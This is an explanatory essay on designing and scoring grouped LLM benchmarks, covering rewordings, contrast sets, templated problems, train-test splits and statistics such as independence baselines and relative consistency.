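Rewordings are easy to produce, and they show whether a model depends on the exact phrasing of a question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that only a minority of the tested models consistently chose the same answer across all paraphrases of a question. Several of the most consistent models had low accuracy. This is possible because a model that always picks the first option would be perfectly consistent, even if that option was often wrong.

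For logic problems, software can do the rewording and prove that the meaning is unchanged. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) presents a tool that stores each problem both in English and as logical formulas. The tool applies one of 20 rewrites to the formulas, such as reordering the premises or adding a double negation. A language model translates only the changed statements back into English, so the rest of the problem keeps its original wording. Zhou and colleagues tested six models on 3,091 pairs of original and rewritten problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 73.53% of the original problems, but both versions in only 60.97% of the pairs.

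Models contradicted themselves in 33.78% of the pairs with a rewritten conclusion but only 16.33% of those with restructured premises. Some of that difference may come from clumsy English, since logically equivalent sentences can differ in how easy they are to read. In one pair, the original conclusion is "A large complex is southeast of Baku", while the rewritten conclusion is about "at least one x" that "bears relation SoutheastOf to baku".

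A more basic limitation is that rewording a question does not change its correct answer. A model that has memorised the answer to the cowboy riddle can pick it again from the same four options, even if they are shuffled, because it can recognise the answer's text. Solving both versions is therefore evidence that the model can handle a change of wording, but it does not show whether the model reasoned or recalled the answer. To rule out a memorised answer, the group needs at least one item with a different answer.

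### Small edits that change the answer

Contrast sets change the answer while changing as little else as possible. Gardner and colleagues define them using what they call a local decision boundary. Let $x$ be an original test input and $d(x,x')$ its distance from another input $x'$. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set of all inputs within some small distance $\epsilon$, together with their correct labels $y'$:

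$$\{(x',y') \mid d(x,x')<\epsilon\}.$$

Here, "boundary" means the whole neighbourhood with its labels, rather than the usual surface separating one label from another. This definition also works for text, which has no continuous space in which to draw a surface. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually one in which $y'$ differs from the original label $y$.

Nobody has a good formula for the distance between two sentences, so in practice experts judge what counts as a small edit. In NLVR2, for example, a model must classify a sentence about two pictures as true or false. One sentence correctly states that two similarly coloured and similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in one image. Gardner and colleagues made it false in three ways, by changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". They also replaced one of the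 pictures while keeping the original sentence.

A small edit preserves the accidental features of the original. If the sentence's length or some word in it happened to indicate "true" in the training data, the edited sentence still has that feature, and a model that relies on it will give both sentences the same answer. The group also has to include the original, because all the edited dog sentences are false and a model that always answers "false" would fail only on the original.

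An edit can also introduce a new cue. If an annotator makes most sentences false by inserting "not", a model that associates "not" with falsehood will pass. A contrast set contains only a few of an input's possible neighbours, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that it can show that a model's decisions near the original are wrong, but not that they are right.

Each edit took 1 to 3 minutes on average for most of the ten datasets in the study, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. Sentence parsing took 15 minutes per example because the annotators had to redo the grammatical analysis. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's own creators do this work, since crowd workers may not know exactly which abilities the dataset should test. They also advise against choosing edits by watching a model fail, because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

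In 2020, they considered it impractical to generate most answer-changing edits automatically, because a program would already need to be able to do the task. Language models can now do many of these tasks. Chen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the problems in which a familiar mathematical rule no longer holds, and then had people check a sample. This saves writing time, but limits the new rules to those the generating model comes up with.

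### The same reasoning in a new setting

A new setting changes most of the words and often the answer, so neither a memorised riddle nor a cue tied to cowboys will help a model answer the pilot question. But a cue in the answer options can remain. The correct answers to the cowboy and pilot questions both have the form "His ... is named" followed by a weekday, and none of the wrong options do. A model that had learned to pick such options would solve all three versions without reading the story. To detect this shortcut, the group would need a question with similar options where that answer is wrong.

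Mathematics problems allow a more controlled change of setting, because the calculation can stay the same. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 grade-school problem templates to 15 languages. Native speakers translated the text and replaced currencies, units and cultural references with local ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues treat two versions as equivalent if they have the same reasoning structure and operations, even when the stories differ.

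However, questions that require the same reasoning may not be equally difficult. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. A model that solves the English version of a question but fails the Marathi one may therefore just be worse at Marathi. The same problem can arise within one language, where it is harder to notice, as with the BRAINTEASER scenes that are easier than the riddles they came from.

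### Templates with new numbers

Yao and colleagues built VAR-MATH from 100 problems in three American mathematics competitions: AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One of the problems asks for the area of the region

$$\bigl||x|-1\bigr|+\bigl||y|-1\bigr|\le 1.$$

They turn each problem into a template in four steps.

**Structural analysis.** The designer works out how the answer depends on the numbers in the problem. Where $x$ and $y$ are both positive, the condition becomes $|x-1|+|y-1|\le 1$, which describes a diamond centred on (1, 1) with diagonals of length 2 and area 2. The absolute values around $x$ and $y$ produce a mirror image in each of the other three quadrants, so the total area is 8.

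**Symbolic parameterization.** Variables replace the numbers, each with a range of permitted values. The area problem becomes

$$\bigl||x|-a\bigr|+\bigl||y|-a\bigr|\le a.$$

All three 1s need to become the same $a$. If the 1 on the right stayed fixed while $a$ grew, the diamonds would move apart but keep their size, and the answer would always be 8. If the number on the right were larger than $a$, the axes would cut through the diamonds and the problem would become harder.

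**Parametric solution.** The designer writes the answer as a function of the variables and verifies it by hand. Each diamond now has diagonals of length $2a$ and area $2a^2$, so the region's area is $8a^2$. The answers for $a=1$, 2 and 3 are 8, 32 and 72.

**Precision.** The designer decides how to round the numbers in the question and the answer. Whole values of $a$ need no rounding, but another template asks for the angle between lines with slopes such as 1/3 and 2. That angle is exactly 45 degrees. Rounding 1/3 to 0.33 in the question would change it to about 45.2 degrees.

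For other problems, the numbers need to be chosen more carefully. In one AIME 2025 problem, six points lie on a line and a seventh lies off it, and the solver must find the area of a triangle from seven given distances. Seven numbers chosen at random would rarely describe a possible figure. Yao and colleagues increase three of the distances by the same amount, which lengthens one segment and leaves the rest of the figure unchanged. If that segment has length $s$, the area is $12(s+31)$, which is 468 for the original length of 8.

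A model that has memorised 8 as the area will fail when $a$ is 2, but one that has memorised the formula $8a^2$, or a standard method for this type of problem, will pass even if it could not have worked out the solution.

Another weakness is that the answer never changes in three of the eleven templates published as examples. It is always 45 in the angle problem, 3 in a problem about a jumping frog and 1 in a problem about counting pairs of numbers. The frog lands on any given number with probability 1/2, and the problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, so the answer is 3 whichever number the template uses. A memorised answer therefore solves the whole group, as it does when the problems are only reworded. A designer can catch this by counting the different answers in each group before accepting it.

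In other templates, changing the number changes the difficulty. In one, the task is to find $f(n)$ for $n$ equal to 2019, 2021, 2023, 2027 or 2029, where $f$ is defined by a sum over the divisors of $n$. Since 2027 is prime, it has only two divisors and the answer follows in one line. The original number, 2023, takes much more work because it factors as $7\times 17\times 17$.

A lottery problem becomes ambiguous when the template replaces the 10 in the original set, {1, 2, 3, ..., 9, 10}, with values up to 20. With 12, players choose from {1, 2, 3, ..., 9, 12}. The answer key gives 202, which is correct only if the set includes 10 and 11. If we read the set literally, it still has ten members and the answer is 116, as in the original. A model that answers 116 may have memorized the original answer or read the new set literally.

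Finally, not every problem can become a template. Yao and colleagues converted 86 of the 100. The other 14 seem to have stayed in the benchmark as single questions. AIME 2024, for example, has 24 templates and 6 other problems, and 24 groups of five plus 6 single questions make the 126 questions reported. A model can pass a group of one question by remembering its answer.

### Checking the variants

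A faulty item lowers group-level accuracy more than instance-level accuracy, because one wrong answer fails the whole group. Suppose 3% of items, spread at random, have a wrong or ambiguous key. About 14% of groups of five would then contain at least one faulty item. A perfect model could lose up to 14 points of group-level accuracy but only 3 points of instance-level accuracy, and the difference would look like evidence of a shortcut.

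The answer key is the easiest part to check with a program. Enevoldsen and colleagues test that each template reproduces the original question when filled with its default numbers, and that those numbers satisfy all of the template's conditions. Earlier work had found such mismatches in GSM-Symbolic, the English benchmark they started from. They also generated 20 versions of each problem, gave them to Claude Opus 4.8, and had people review every template the model got wrong.

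This review turned up a question about how much more likely someone is to roll a number greater than 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4, so the answer could be "twice as likely" or "25 percentage points". The revised question asks for percentage points. Reviewing only the failures takes less work, but nobody looks at the template if the model happens to read an ambiguous question as its author did or gets the right answer through a shortcut.

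Answer keys can also be too strict. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) tests whether language models can write programs that solve scheduling, packing and similar problems. Many of these problems have several correct solutions, so the benchmark checks each solution against a list of constraints. Some of the original lists included constraints meant only to speed up the search by ruling out mirror images of a solution, and a checker that uses them will reject a correct answer that is a mirror image. Michailidis and colleagues removed these constraints and corrected problem descriptions that had left out necessary information.

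People usually have to check that the reasoning is unchanged, as they did for BRAINTEASER. The tool by Zhou and colleagues replaces part of this work with the theorem prover Z3, which can establish that two formulas are equivalent. But when a user adds a new type of rewrite, Z3 checks it on just five sample formulas. Z3 also processes only the formulas, not the English sentences, so the tool uses a separate language model to compare each sentence with its formula, and the reliability of that comparison depends on the model.

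Chen and colleagues asked three PhD students to judge 50 of the changed-rule mathematics problems. On average, the students found about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable under the new rule. Faulty questions are therefore unlikely to explain the model's drop of more than 30 points. The sample doesn't show whether applying an unfamiliar rule is harder for everyone, because the students judged the problems but were not timed or scored on solving them.

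Comparing the difficulty of the original and edited questions requires people to answer both. Gardner and colleagues ran this test on four datasets, using at least 100 original questions for each and one edited version of every question. The people who answered had not written the edits.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Change for people | Change for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
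| IMDb (film reviews) | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against claims) | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

The film reviews pass this test easily. On Quoref, people lost nearly half as many points as the model, so a good part of the model's loss could come from harder or faulty questions. Even when people score equally well on two versions, one may be harder for a model because it contains long numbers or unusual words that give people little trouble.

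### Separating training from test

If the designer splits the items at random, the cowboy riddle may end up in the training set and its rewording in the test set. The model can then answer the test item correctly from a memorized training item. The simplest way to prevent this is to assign each group entirely to the training set or the test set. This takes no extra work, but it makes the dataset's limited size more obvious. A fifth of BRAINTEASER's 373 groups is about 75, so each test group is worth 1.3 points of group-level accuracy.

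Assigning whole groups to training or test does not help if different groups share a pattern. For example, another riddle in the training set might also depend on a weekday that is really a name. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the training problems gave almost the same test score as training on the test problems themselves, which suggests that such overlap is common in mathematics. One remedy is to label each group with the reasoning it requires and keep all groups with the same label on one side of the split. McCoy and colleagues similarly held out whole categories of sentences.

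Few reasoning benchmarks have such labels, and adding them takes expert time. Chen and colleagues used an easier substitute. They converted 44,785 problems into vectors that represent their meaning, trained a model on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, and tested it on problems at increasing distances from that centre. This measures how well training carries over to less similar problems, but it doesn't remove shared patterns from the test. Two problems can be about very different subjects, such as trains and bank loans, and still need the same equation. Chen and colleagues also note that computing the vectors differently could change the boundaries.

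A test set can share too few patterns with the training data. For example, if a model has never seen a puzzle that disguises a name as a weekday, it has to invent the trick, which is harder than recognising it in a new story. A low score could then mean that the model lacks the skill altogether, so it would no longer be evidence that the model relied on a shortcut in training.

A split by difficulty avoids this problem because it doesn't hide any type of reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on one difficulty level of the MATH benchmark, and tested all five on every level. The models' overall averages were almost the same, but on each of the harder levels, the model trained on that level scored well above the others. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each level. This takes little extra work if the dataset already has difficulty ratings, but each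 score is based on fewer questions.

### Keeping the test fresh

Even a careful split protects a benchmark only until someone trains on the test questions, which developers may do unknowingly once the questions are online. LiveBench therefore adds new questions every month from recent papers, news and competitions, but Yao and colleagues point out that people must keep selecting and preparing the material. Templates take less work to refresh. Enevoldsen and colleagues released 20 versions of each of their templates, and their code can generate millions more.

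Michailidis and colleagues change the data in a problem instead of its text. The model sees one set of data, such as the jobs and machines in a scheduling problem, and writes a program to solve it. The benchmark then runs the program on other sets of data that the model has not seen, so a program that just prints the answer for the first set will fail. But only 23 of the 164 problems have additional data, and the other 141 are tested only on the data the model saw. The additional data are public, like the rest of the benchmark, so they could become training data later.

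Test questions with new numbers or new data still have the regularities of the generator that produced them. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 questions that used the templates of VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, but came from different scenes. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 36.7 to 57.1 when tested with the videos, and from 25.9 to 44.7 when tested without them. The model could therefore achieve most of the improvement without seeing what the questions were about. None of the test questions had leaked, and new ones from the same templates would have given a similar result.

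A designer could keep the templates private, but then nobody else can find the mistakes in them. Enevoldsen and colleagues found and fixed several inconsistencies in GSM-Symbolic because its templates were available. Contrast sets present the same dilemma. Gardner and colleagues published theirs for testing but provided no matching training set, because a model could learn the regularities of the edits and pass the test with a new shortcut. Others can still train on the published variants. One compromise is to publish enough templates for others to inspect the method and keep the rest for testing, although outsiders then can't check the quality of the private ones.

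### Screening out questions with exposed answers

Designers can also remove questions that a model answers correctly without the picture or passage they depend on. They usually screen with an existing model, but Brown and colleagues show that this misses regularities the model has not yet learned. Without the visual input, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions of both VSI-Bench and MMStar. MMStar's creators had already screened it this way. After Brown and colleagues trained the model on the text of some test questions, its score on the rest rose by 13.6 points for VSI-Bench and 5.4 for MMStar.

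The cues are easy to find. Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. Training the text-only model and scoring all 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench takes about 36 minutes on one GPU.

Removing the exposed questions takes more work and leaves a smaller test set. Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each question type in VSI-Bench and discarded 54% of the questions. The fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The difference grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4, so the improvement came from which questions the filters removed. An automatic version of the filter produced a difference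 of 14.1 to 14.7 points.

But the screened benchmark no longer measures quite the same thing. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues offer the result as a separate benchmark, not a replacement. Screening also can't separate flaws in the questions from knowledge the model already has. Without the pictures, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level subjects. Training on the test text hardly helped on MMMU, so GPT-4o's success probably came from general knowledge.

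Screening questions one at a time can be counterproductive in a grouped test. When a cue gives away the answer to an original question, a model that follows the cue gets that question right and its edited counterpart wrong, which is what makes the pair informative. Discarding the original removes that comparison. It makes more sense to discard a group only when the partial input is enough to solve all of its items.

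### Open answers and the headline score

Enevoldsen and colleagues prefer problems with numerical answers, partly because multiple-choice options can give away the answer. But numerical answers can also follow patterns that a model can learn. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, training on the test text raised the score on numerical questions from 24.0 to 46.0, a larger gain than on multiple-choice questions. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2, and the benchmark gives partial credit for a number close to the right one, so guessing a typical value often earns some credit. Designers can make such guesses less effective by choosing the numbers in a template so that the answers are well spread out.

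The main difficulty with open answers is marking them. The trial with free answers showed that marking was too unreliable for the riddles in BRAINTEASER. Numbers are easier to mark, but the marking program still has to find the answer in the response. Enevoldsen and colleagues ask for the final number in a box and mark a response as wrong if the program can't read one. They regard following this instruction as part of the task. In a grouped test, one missing box would then fail the whole group, and the result would look the same as a reasoning error.

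A well-designed group has little influence on how people judge a model if the published ranking uses ordinary accuracy, so Yao and colleagues recommend their all-or-nothing strict score as the main result. Michailidis and colleagues define a similar score but use accuracy on the single visible set of data in most of their experiments.

*RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about aerial video in visible and infrared light, uses a main score that squares the share of correct answers in each group. A model that answers three of four questions correctly gets 0.56 for that group, compared with 0.75 under ordinary averaging and 0 under the strict rule. The squared score loses less information than the strict one and is less sensitive to a single faulty question, but it gives substantial credit to a model that fails only on the item designed to break its shortcut. The models tested on *RAVEN-Bench*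 ranked broadly the same under all three scores, and the published scoring program can compute all three from the same answers.

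## Computing the scores and the gap to expect without a shortcut

A gap between instance-level and group-level accuracy suggests a shortcut only if it is larger than ordinary errors would produce. For example, a model that answers 90% of items correctly, with unrelated errors, gets every item right in only 73% of groups of three. Comparing a model's group-level accuracy with this kind of estimate can still mislead, because very hard puzzles can hide a shortcut and edits that are harder than the originals can widen the gap without one.

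### The range of possible group scores

Suppose each of $G$ groups has $k$ items, one of each type. In BRAINTEASER, $k$ is 3 and the types are original, reworded and new scene. Let $a_j$ be the accuracy on items of type $j$, $\bar a$ the instance-level accuracy (the average of the $a_j$) and $A$ the group-level accuracy.

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives each group the score of its worst item. This is the same as the all-or-nothing score when items are marked right or wrong, but it also works for measures that give partial credit.

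The item accuracies limit what the group score can be. The upper limit is the lowest $a_j$, since a solved group has no wrong items. For the lower limit, it is easier to count failures. Every failed group contains at least one wrong item, so the share of failed groups is at most $\sum_j(1-a_j)$. Together,

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_j a_j-(k-1)\Bigr)\ \le\ A\ \le\ \min_j a_j .$$

If a model scores 90% on each of the three types, its group score must lie between 70% and 90%. It is 70% if no group contains more than one error, and 90% if the errors for all three types fall in the same groups. The invented model from the cowboy example got 75% of the originals, 50% of the rewordings and 75% of the new scenes right, so its group score of 25% was in the middle of the possible range, 0 to 50%.

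The limits can also be used to check published figures quickly. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, a model scores 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, so it should classify both reviews correctly in at least 78.0% of the pairs. The reported figure is slightly lower, at 77.8%, probably because the 93.8% covers the full test set, while the pairs use only 488 of its reviews. Computing the original accuracy only on the originals that belong to groups is safer.

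### Unrelated errors

If errors on the items of a group are unrelated, the expected group score is the product of the item accuracies, $\prod_j a_j$. This is the independence baseline. Three items at 90% give $0.9^3$, or 72.9%. The baseline falls quickly as groups get larger:

| Items per group | 99% per item | 90% per item | 80% per item | Guessing among four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 25.0% |
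| 2 | 98.0% | 81.0% | 64.0% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 72.9% | 51.2% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 59.0% | 32.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 34.9% | 10.7% | under 0.001% |

A group score from pairs is therefore not comparable with one from VAR-MATH, which has up to five versions of each problem. One way to make them comparable is to score the larger groups on smaller random subsets. If a model gets $s$ of a group's $n$ items right, the share of $k$-item subsets it solves completely is $\binom{s}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. For example, a model that gets 18 of 20 items right completely solves 55% of the five-item subsets.

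The last column of the table assumes that the model guesses independently on each item, which gives a chance level of 1/64 for three four-option items. A model that repeats its first guess on the reworded puzzle will solve 1/16 of BRAINTEASER's groups, although it is still guessing. If the edit changes the answer, a model that repeats its guess never solves a pair.

Chance is also higher when the tests within a group share the same scores. Winoground, a benchmark of matching images and captions, has groups of two images and two captions. The model scores all four pairings and solves the group if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives a chance level of 1/4 for choosing the captions, 1/4 for choosing the images and 1/6 for the whole group. The group level is higher than the product of the other two, 1/16, because 4 of the 24 possible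 orderings of the four scores put the two correct pairings on top.

### Puzzles of unequal difficulty

Errors within a group are rarely unrelated, since some puzzles are hard in every version. Suppose the model solves each item of group $g$ with probability $p_g$. For pairs, the expected group score is the average of $p_g^2$, which equals

$$\bar a^{\,2}+\operatorname{Var}(p_g).$$

The variance cannot be negative, so differences in difficulty raise the group score above the baseline. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 80% of the puzzles and never solves the rest has a group score of 80%, compared with a baseline of 64% for pairs.

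*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulates questions about shared reading passages by drawing each passage's solve probability from a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta))$. Here $\theta$ is the model's overall accuracy, and a smaller $d$ makes the passages differ more. For groups of three at 90% accuracy, the expected group score is 72.9% when all puzzles are equally hard, 77.3% when $d$ is 4 and 82.7% when $d$ is 1.

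So a model without a shortcut should usually do better than the independence baseline. A score that only matches the baseline may already be too low, but calculating the shortfall requires an estimate of how difficulty varies.

### Two parts of the gap

The gap between the originals and the groups has two parts. If $a_1$ is the accuracy on the originals and $m$ is the lowest accuracy on any type of item, then

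$$a_1-A=(a_1-m)+(m-A).$$

The first part of the gap is the drop from the originals to the hardest type of variant. The second appears because the model fails different items in different groups. In the cowboy example, each part contributes 25 points to the 50-point gap. The independence baseline for that model is $0.75\times0.5\times0.75$, or 28%, so its group score of 25% is about what we would expect if its errors were unrelated.

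Gardner and colleagues' results on four datasets with one edited version per original show how much the parts can vary. MC-TACO contains commonsense questions about time, such as how often a character drinks. The parsing task is to identify which word in a sentence another word belongs to.

| Dataset | Originals | Edited | Groups | Independence baseline | Drop to edited items | Failures in different groups |
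|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 | 18.7 | 28.7 |
| ROPES | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 24.0 | 6.0 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

ROPES and MC-TACO both have a gap of about 30 points. On MC-TACO, most of it comes from the lower accuracy on edited questions, whereas on ROPES the two parts are nearly equal. If errors were unrelated, the second part would be 17.0 points on ROPES, 8.7 on MC-TACO and 8.3 on PERSPECTRUM, but the actual figures are all smaller. Only the parser's second part is larger than expected, at 28.7 points compared with 16.2.

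The first part is harmless if it arises only because the edited questions are harder, but a model also loses points on them if it has memorised the originals or relies on a cue that favours the originals. People's scores help to separate these explanations. On ROPES, people's scores fell far less than the model's, so greater difficulty probably explains only a small share of the drop.

### A model that reasons on 60% of pairs

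Winograd schemas show how a shortcut affects pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. As *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out, a clue that doesn't depend on the changed word has to be wrong in one of the two sentences.

A model might reason correctly on 60% of such pairs and follow an unchanged cue on the other 40%. It would get both sentences right in each pair it reasons through and exactly one right in each of the others. Its instance-level accuracy would be $0.6+0.4\times0.5$, or 80%, and its group-level accuracy would be 60%. If a model had the same instance-level accuracy but its errors were independent within each pair, it would get both sentences right in $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the pairs. The two group-level scores differ by only four points,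 even though the first model uses a shortcut on 40% of the pairs.

The failures differ more clearly:

| Result for the pair | Reasoning on 60%, cue on 40% | Unrelated errors at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 64% |
| Exactly one right | 40% | 32% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 4% |

For pairs, we can calculate this breakdown from scores that papers usually publish. The share with exactly one right is $a_1+a_2-2A$, and the share with both wrong is $1-a_1-a_2+A$. If the parser's original accuracy holds for the sentences in the pairs, it got exactly one right in 76% of pairs and neither right in 7%. If its errors on the two sentences in a pair were independent, those shares would be 51% and 19%.

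The sentences in the parsing test explain this pattern. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In the edited sentence, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser attaches the phrase based on the words "demanded talks with", and that the words after them almost never change the result.

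A measure from research on vision reduces this pattern to one number. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compares the errors of image-recognition networks and people on the same pictures. Two observers who are both 90% accurate agree on many pictures whatever they do, so the measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}.$$

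We can apply kappa to pairs by counting a pair as agreement when the model gets both items right or both wrong. The model that reasons on 60% of pairs has 60% agreement, compared with the 68% that unrelated errors would give, so its kappa is −0.25. The parser's is about −0.49, and the ROPES model's is 0.09. Differences in difficulty between groups push kappa up, so they cannot explain a negative value. However, a model that answers "true" to everything would also have a negative kappa on true-or-false pairs. We can therefore tell from a negative kappa that the model didn't respond to the edit, but not which cue it followed, if any.

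When puzzles are hard, comparing the group score with the baseline can fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40% of pairs, follows the cue on another 40%, getting one item right in each, and gets both items wrong on the remaining 20%. Its item accuracy is 60% and its group score is 40%, which is above the baseline of 36%. The model uses the shortcut as often as before, but the pairs it gets entirely wrong offset the shortcut's effect on the gap.

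The comparison also fails if the cue favours the originals. The 80% model scores equally on both types of sentence only if the cue is right equally often for each. In a benchmark made by editing existing questions, the cue usually comes from how people wrote the originals. At the extreme, the model gets 100% of the originals and 60% of the edited questions right. The independence baseline is then 60%, the same as the group score, so the whole 40-point gap falls in the first part and it looks as if the edited questions are just harder.

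### A cue that leaves no gap

Suppose giveaways in the options, like the phrase "is named" in the cowboy and pilot answers, let a model solve all three versions of 90% of the puzzles, and it gets every version of the rest wrong. The model then scores 90% on both groups and every type of item. Its gap is zero, as it would be if it had solved the same puzzles by reasoning.

Elazar and colleagues found a partial case of this in real data. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on Winogrande, a large set of crowd-written Winograd-style questions, and tested it on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. They then removed the two candidate nouns from the test sentences, leaving text like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still received each candidate separately as a possible answer.

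| Test sentences | Single sentences | Pairs | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Without the candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% | 36.9% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% | 42.1% |
| Only that part, easy associations excluded | 59.9% | 25.0% | 35.9% |

Without the candidates, the model solved 40% of the pairs, compared with 25% by chance. It must have used a cue that changes with the answer, such as an association between "large" and "trophy". Its group score is above the independence baseline, so comparing the two would not reveal a shortcut. Some of this success may come from ordinary knowledge, since anyone given "trophy" and "suitcase" can guess which goes into which.

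Group scoring worked better on the partial sentences. In the last row, Elazar and colleagues left out examples that earlier researchers had judged solvable by simple association. The model still got 60% of the single sentences right, but its score on pairs fell to chance. Whatever it had learned about those sentences mostly favored the same answer for both sentences in a pair.

### Relative consistency

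Johnson and Marasović compare a model's group score with all the group scores it could have had with the same number of correct answers. In the cowboy example, the model got 8 of 12 items right, and there are 495 ways to choose which 8. In 81 of them no puzzle is completely solved, in 324 one is, and in 90 two are. The model solved one, so 405 of the 495 arrangements give a group score no higher than that. Its relative consistency is 405/495, or 82%.

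For $n$ pairs with $a$ correct items in total, the number of arrangements is $\binom{2n}{a}$. The number with exactly $c$ solved pairs is

$$m(c,a)=\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}.$$

The first factor chooses the solved pairs. The remaining $a-2c$ correct items must all go to different pairs, since two in one pair would solve it, and the second factor chooses those pairs. The power of two counts which item in each of them is right. Relative consistency is then

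$$RC(c,a)=\frac{\sum_{c'\le c} m(c',a)}{\binom{2n}{a}} .$$

On 100 pairs, the model that reasons on 60% of pairs has 160 correct items and 60 solved pairs. Its relative consistency is 0.7%, so the four-point shortfall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Johnson and Marasović's best illustration is a comparison of two results with almost the same group score:

| Task | Pairs | Accuracy over all items | Group-level accuracy | Relative consistency |
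|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD parsing | 150 | 55.3% | 17.3% | about 0% |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1% | 17.6% | 97.8% |

With many pairs, random arrangements have an average group score of about $\bar a^{\,2}$ and a standard deviation of about $\bar a(1-\bar a)/\sqrt n$. For the parser, the average is 30.6% and the standard deviation is 2.0 points, so its actual score is more than six standard deviations below the average. For ROPES, the average is 16.1% and the standard deviation is 0.8 points, so the model's score is about two standard deviations above the average.

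A high relative consistency can therefore be due more to a large dataset than to a large effect. The ROPES model is only 1.5 points above the average. With 100 pairs and the same percentages, it would be less than one standard deviation above it.

Relative consistency also doesn't measure how good a model is. Johnson and Marasović compare a model with 65% accuracy and a 45% group score on 100 pairs with another that has 75% and 55%. The second model is better on both measures, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first, because a more accurate model is expected to solve more pairs.

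The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is untrue. If some groups are harder than others, correct answers cluster in the easier groups and relative consistency rises. On ROPES, the entire excess over random arrangements could arise if the model's chance of solving a question varied between groups with a standard deviation of about 12 points. That spread is modest, so the 97.8% is weak evidence that the model answers related questions especially consistently.

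If the edited items are harder than the originals, relative consistency falls. The model that gets 100% of the originals and 60% of the edited items has solved as many pairs as those accuracies allow, but with 100 pairs its relative consistency is again 0.7%. It would be 0.7% whether a shortcut or harder questions caused the lower accuracy on the edited items. For the parser, the difference between originals and edits lowers the expected group score only from 30.6% to 29.8%, so it cannot explain the result.

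Larger groups add another complication when they mix rewordings with edits that can change the answer. CondaQA, a set of reading questions about negation, has three variants of each passage. One rewords the negation, one changes what is negated, and one removes the negation. Johnson and Marasović give the scores of UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model, after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Scored together | Accuracy over all items | Group-level accuracy | Accuracy multiplied across items | Relative consistency |
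|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and rewording | 66.3% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Original and changed scope | 66.8% | 42.9% | 44.7% | 17.1% |
| Original and negation removed | 67.1% | 42.4% | 45.0% | 10.1% |
| All four versions | 67.2% | 27.0% | 20.4% | 99.9% |

The score for all four versions looks excellent because of the rewordings. The model tends to get a passage and its rewording both right or both wrong, which hides the weaker results on the other two kinds of edit. For this reason, Johnson and Marasović recommend scoring pairs in which one item has a certain feature and the other lacks it.

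### Uncertainty in grouped scores

A benchmark's designer chooses groups, so the margin of error depends on the number of groups. The standard error of group-level accuracy $A$ over $G$ groups is roughly $\sqrt{A(1-A)/G}$. With BRAINTEASER's 75 or so test groups and a score of 50%, that is 5.8 points, and a 95% interval extends about 11 points either way. The gap measured from the originals has the same kind of error, because it is also a proportion of groups, namely those in which the model solves the original but misses at least one variant.

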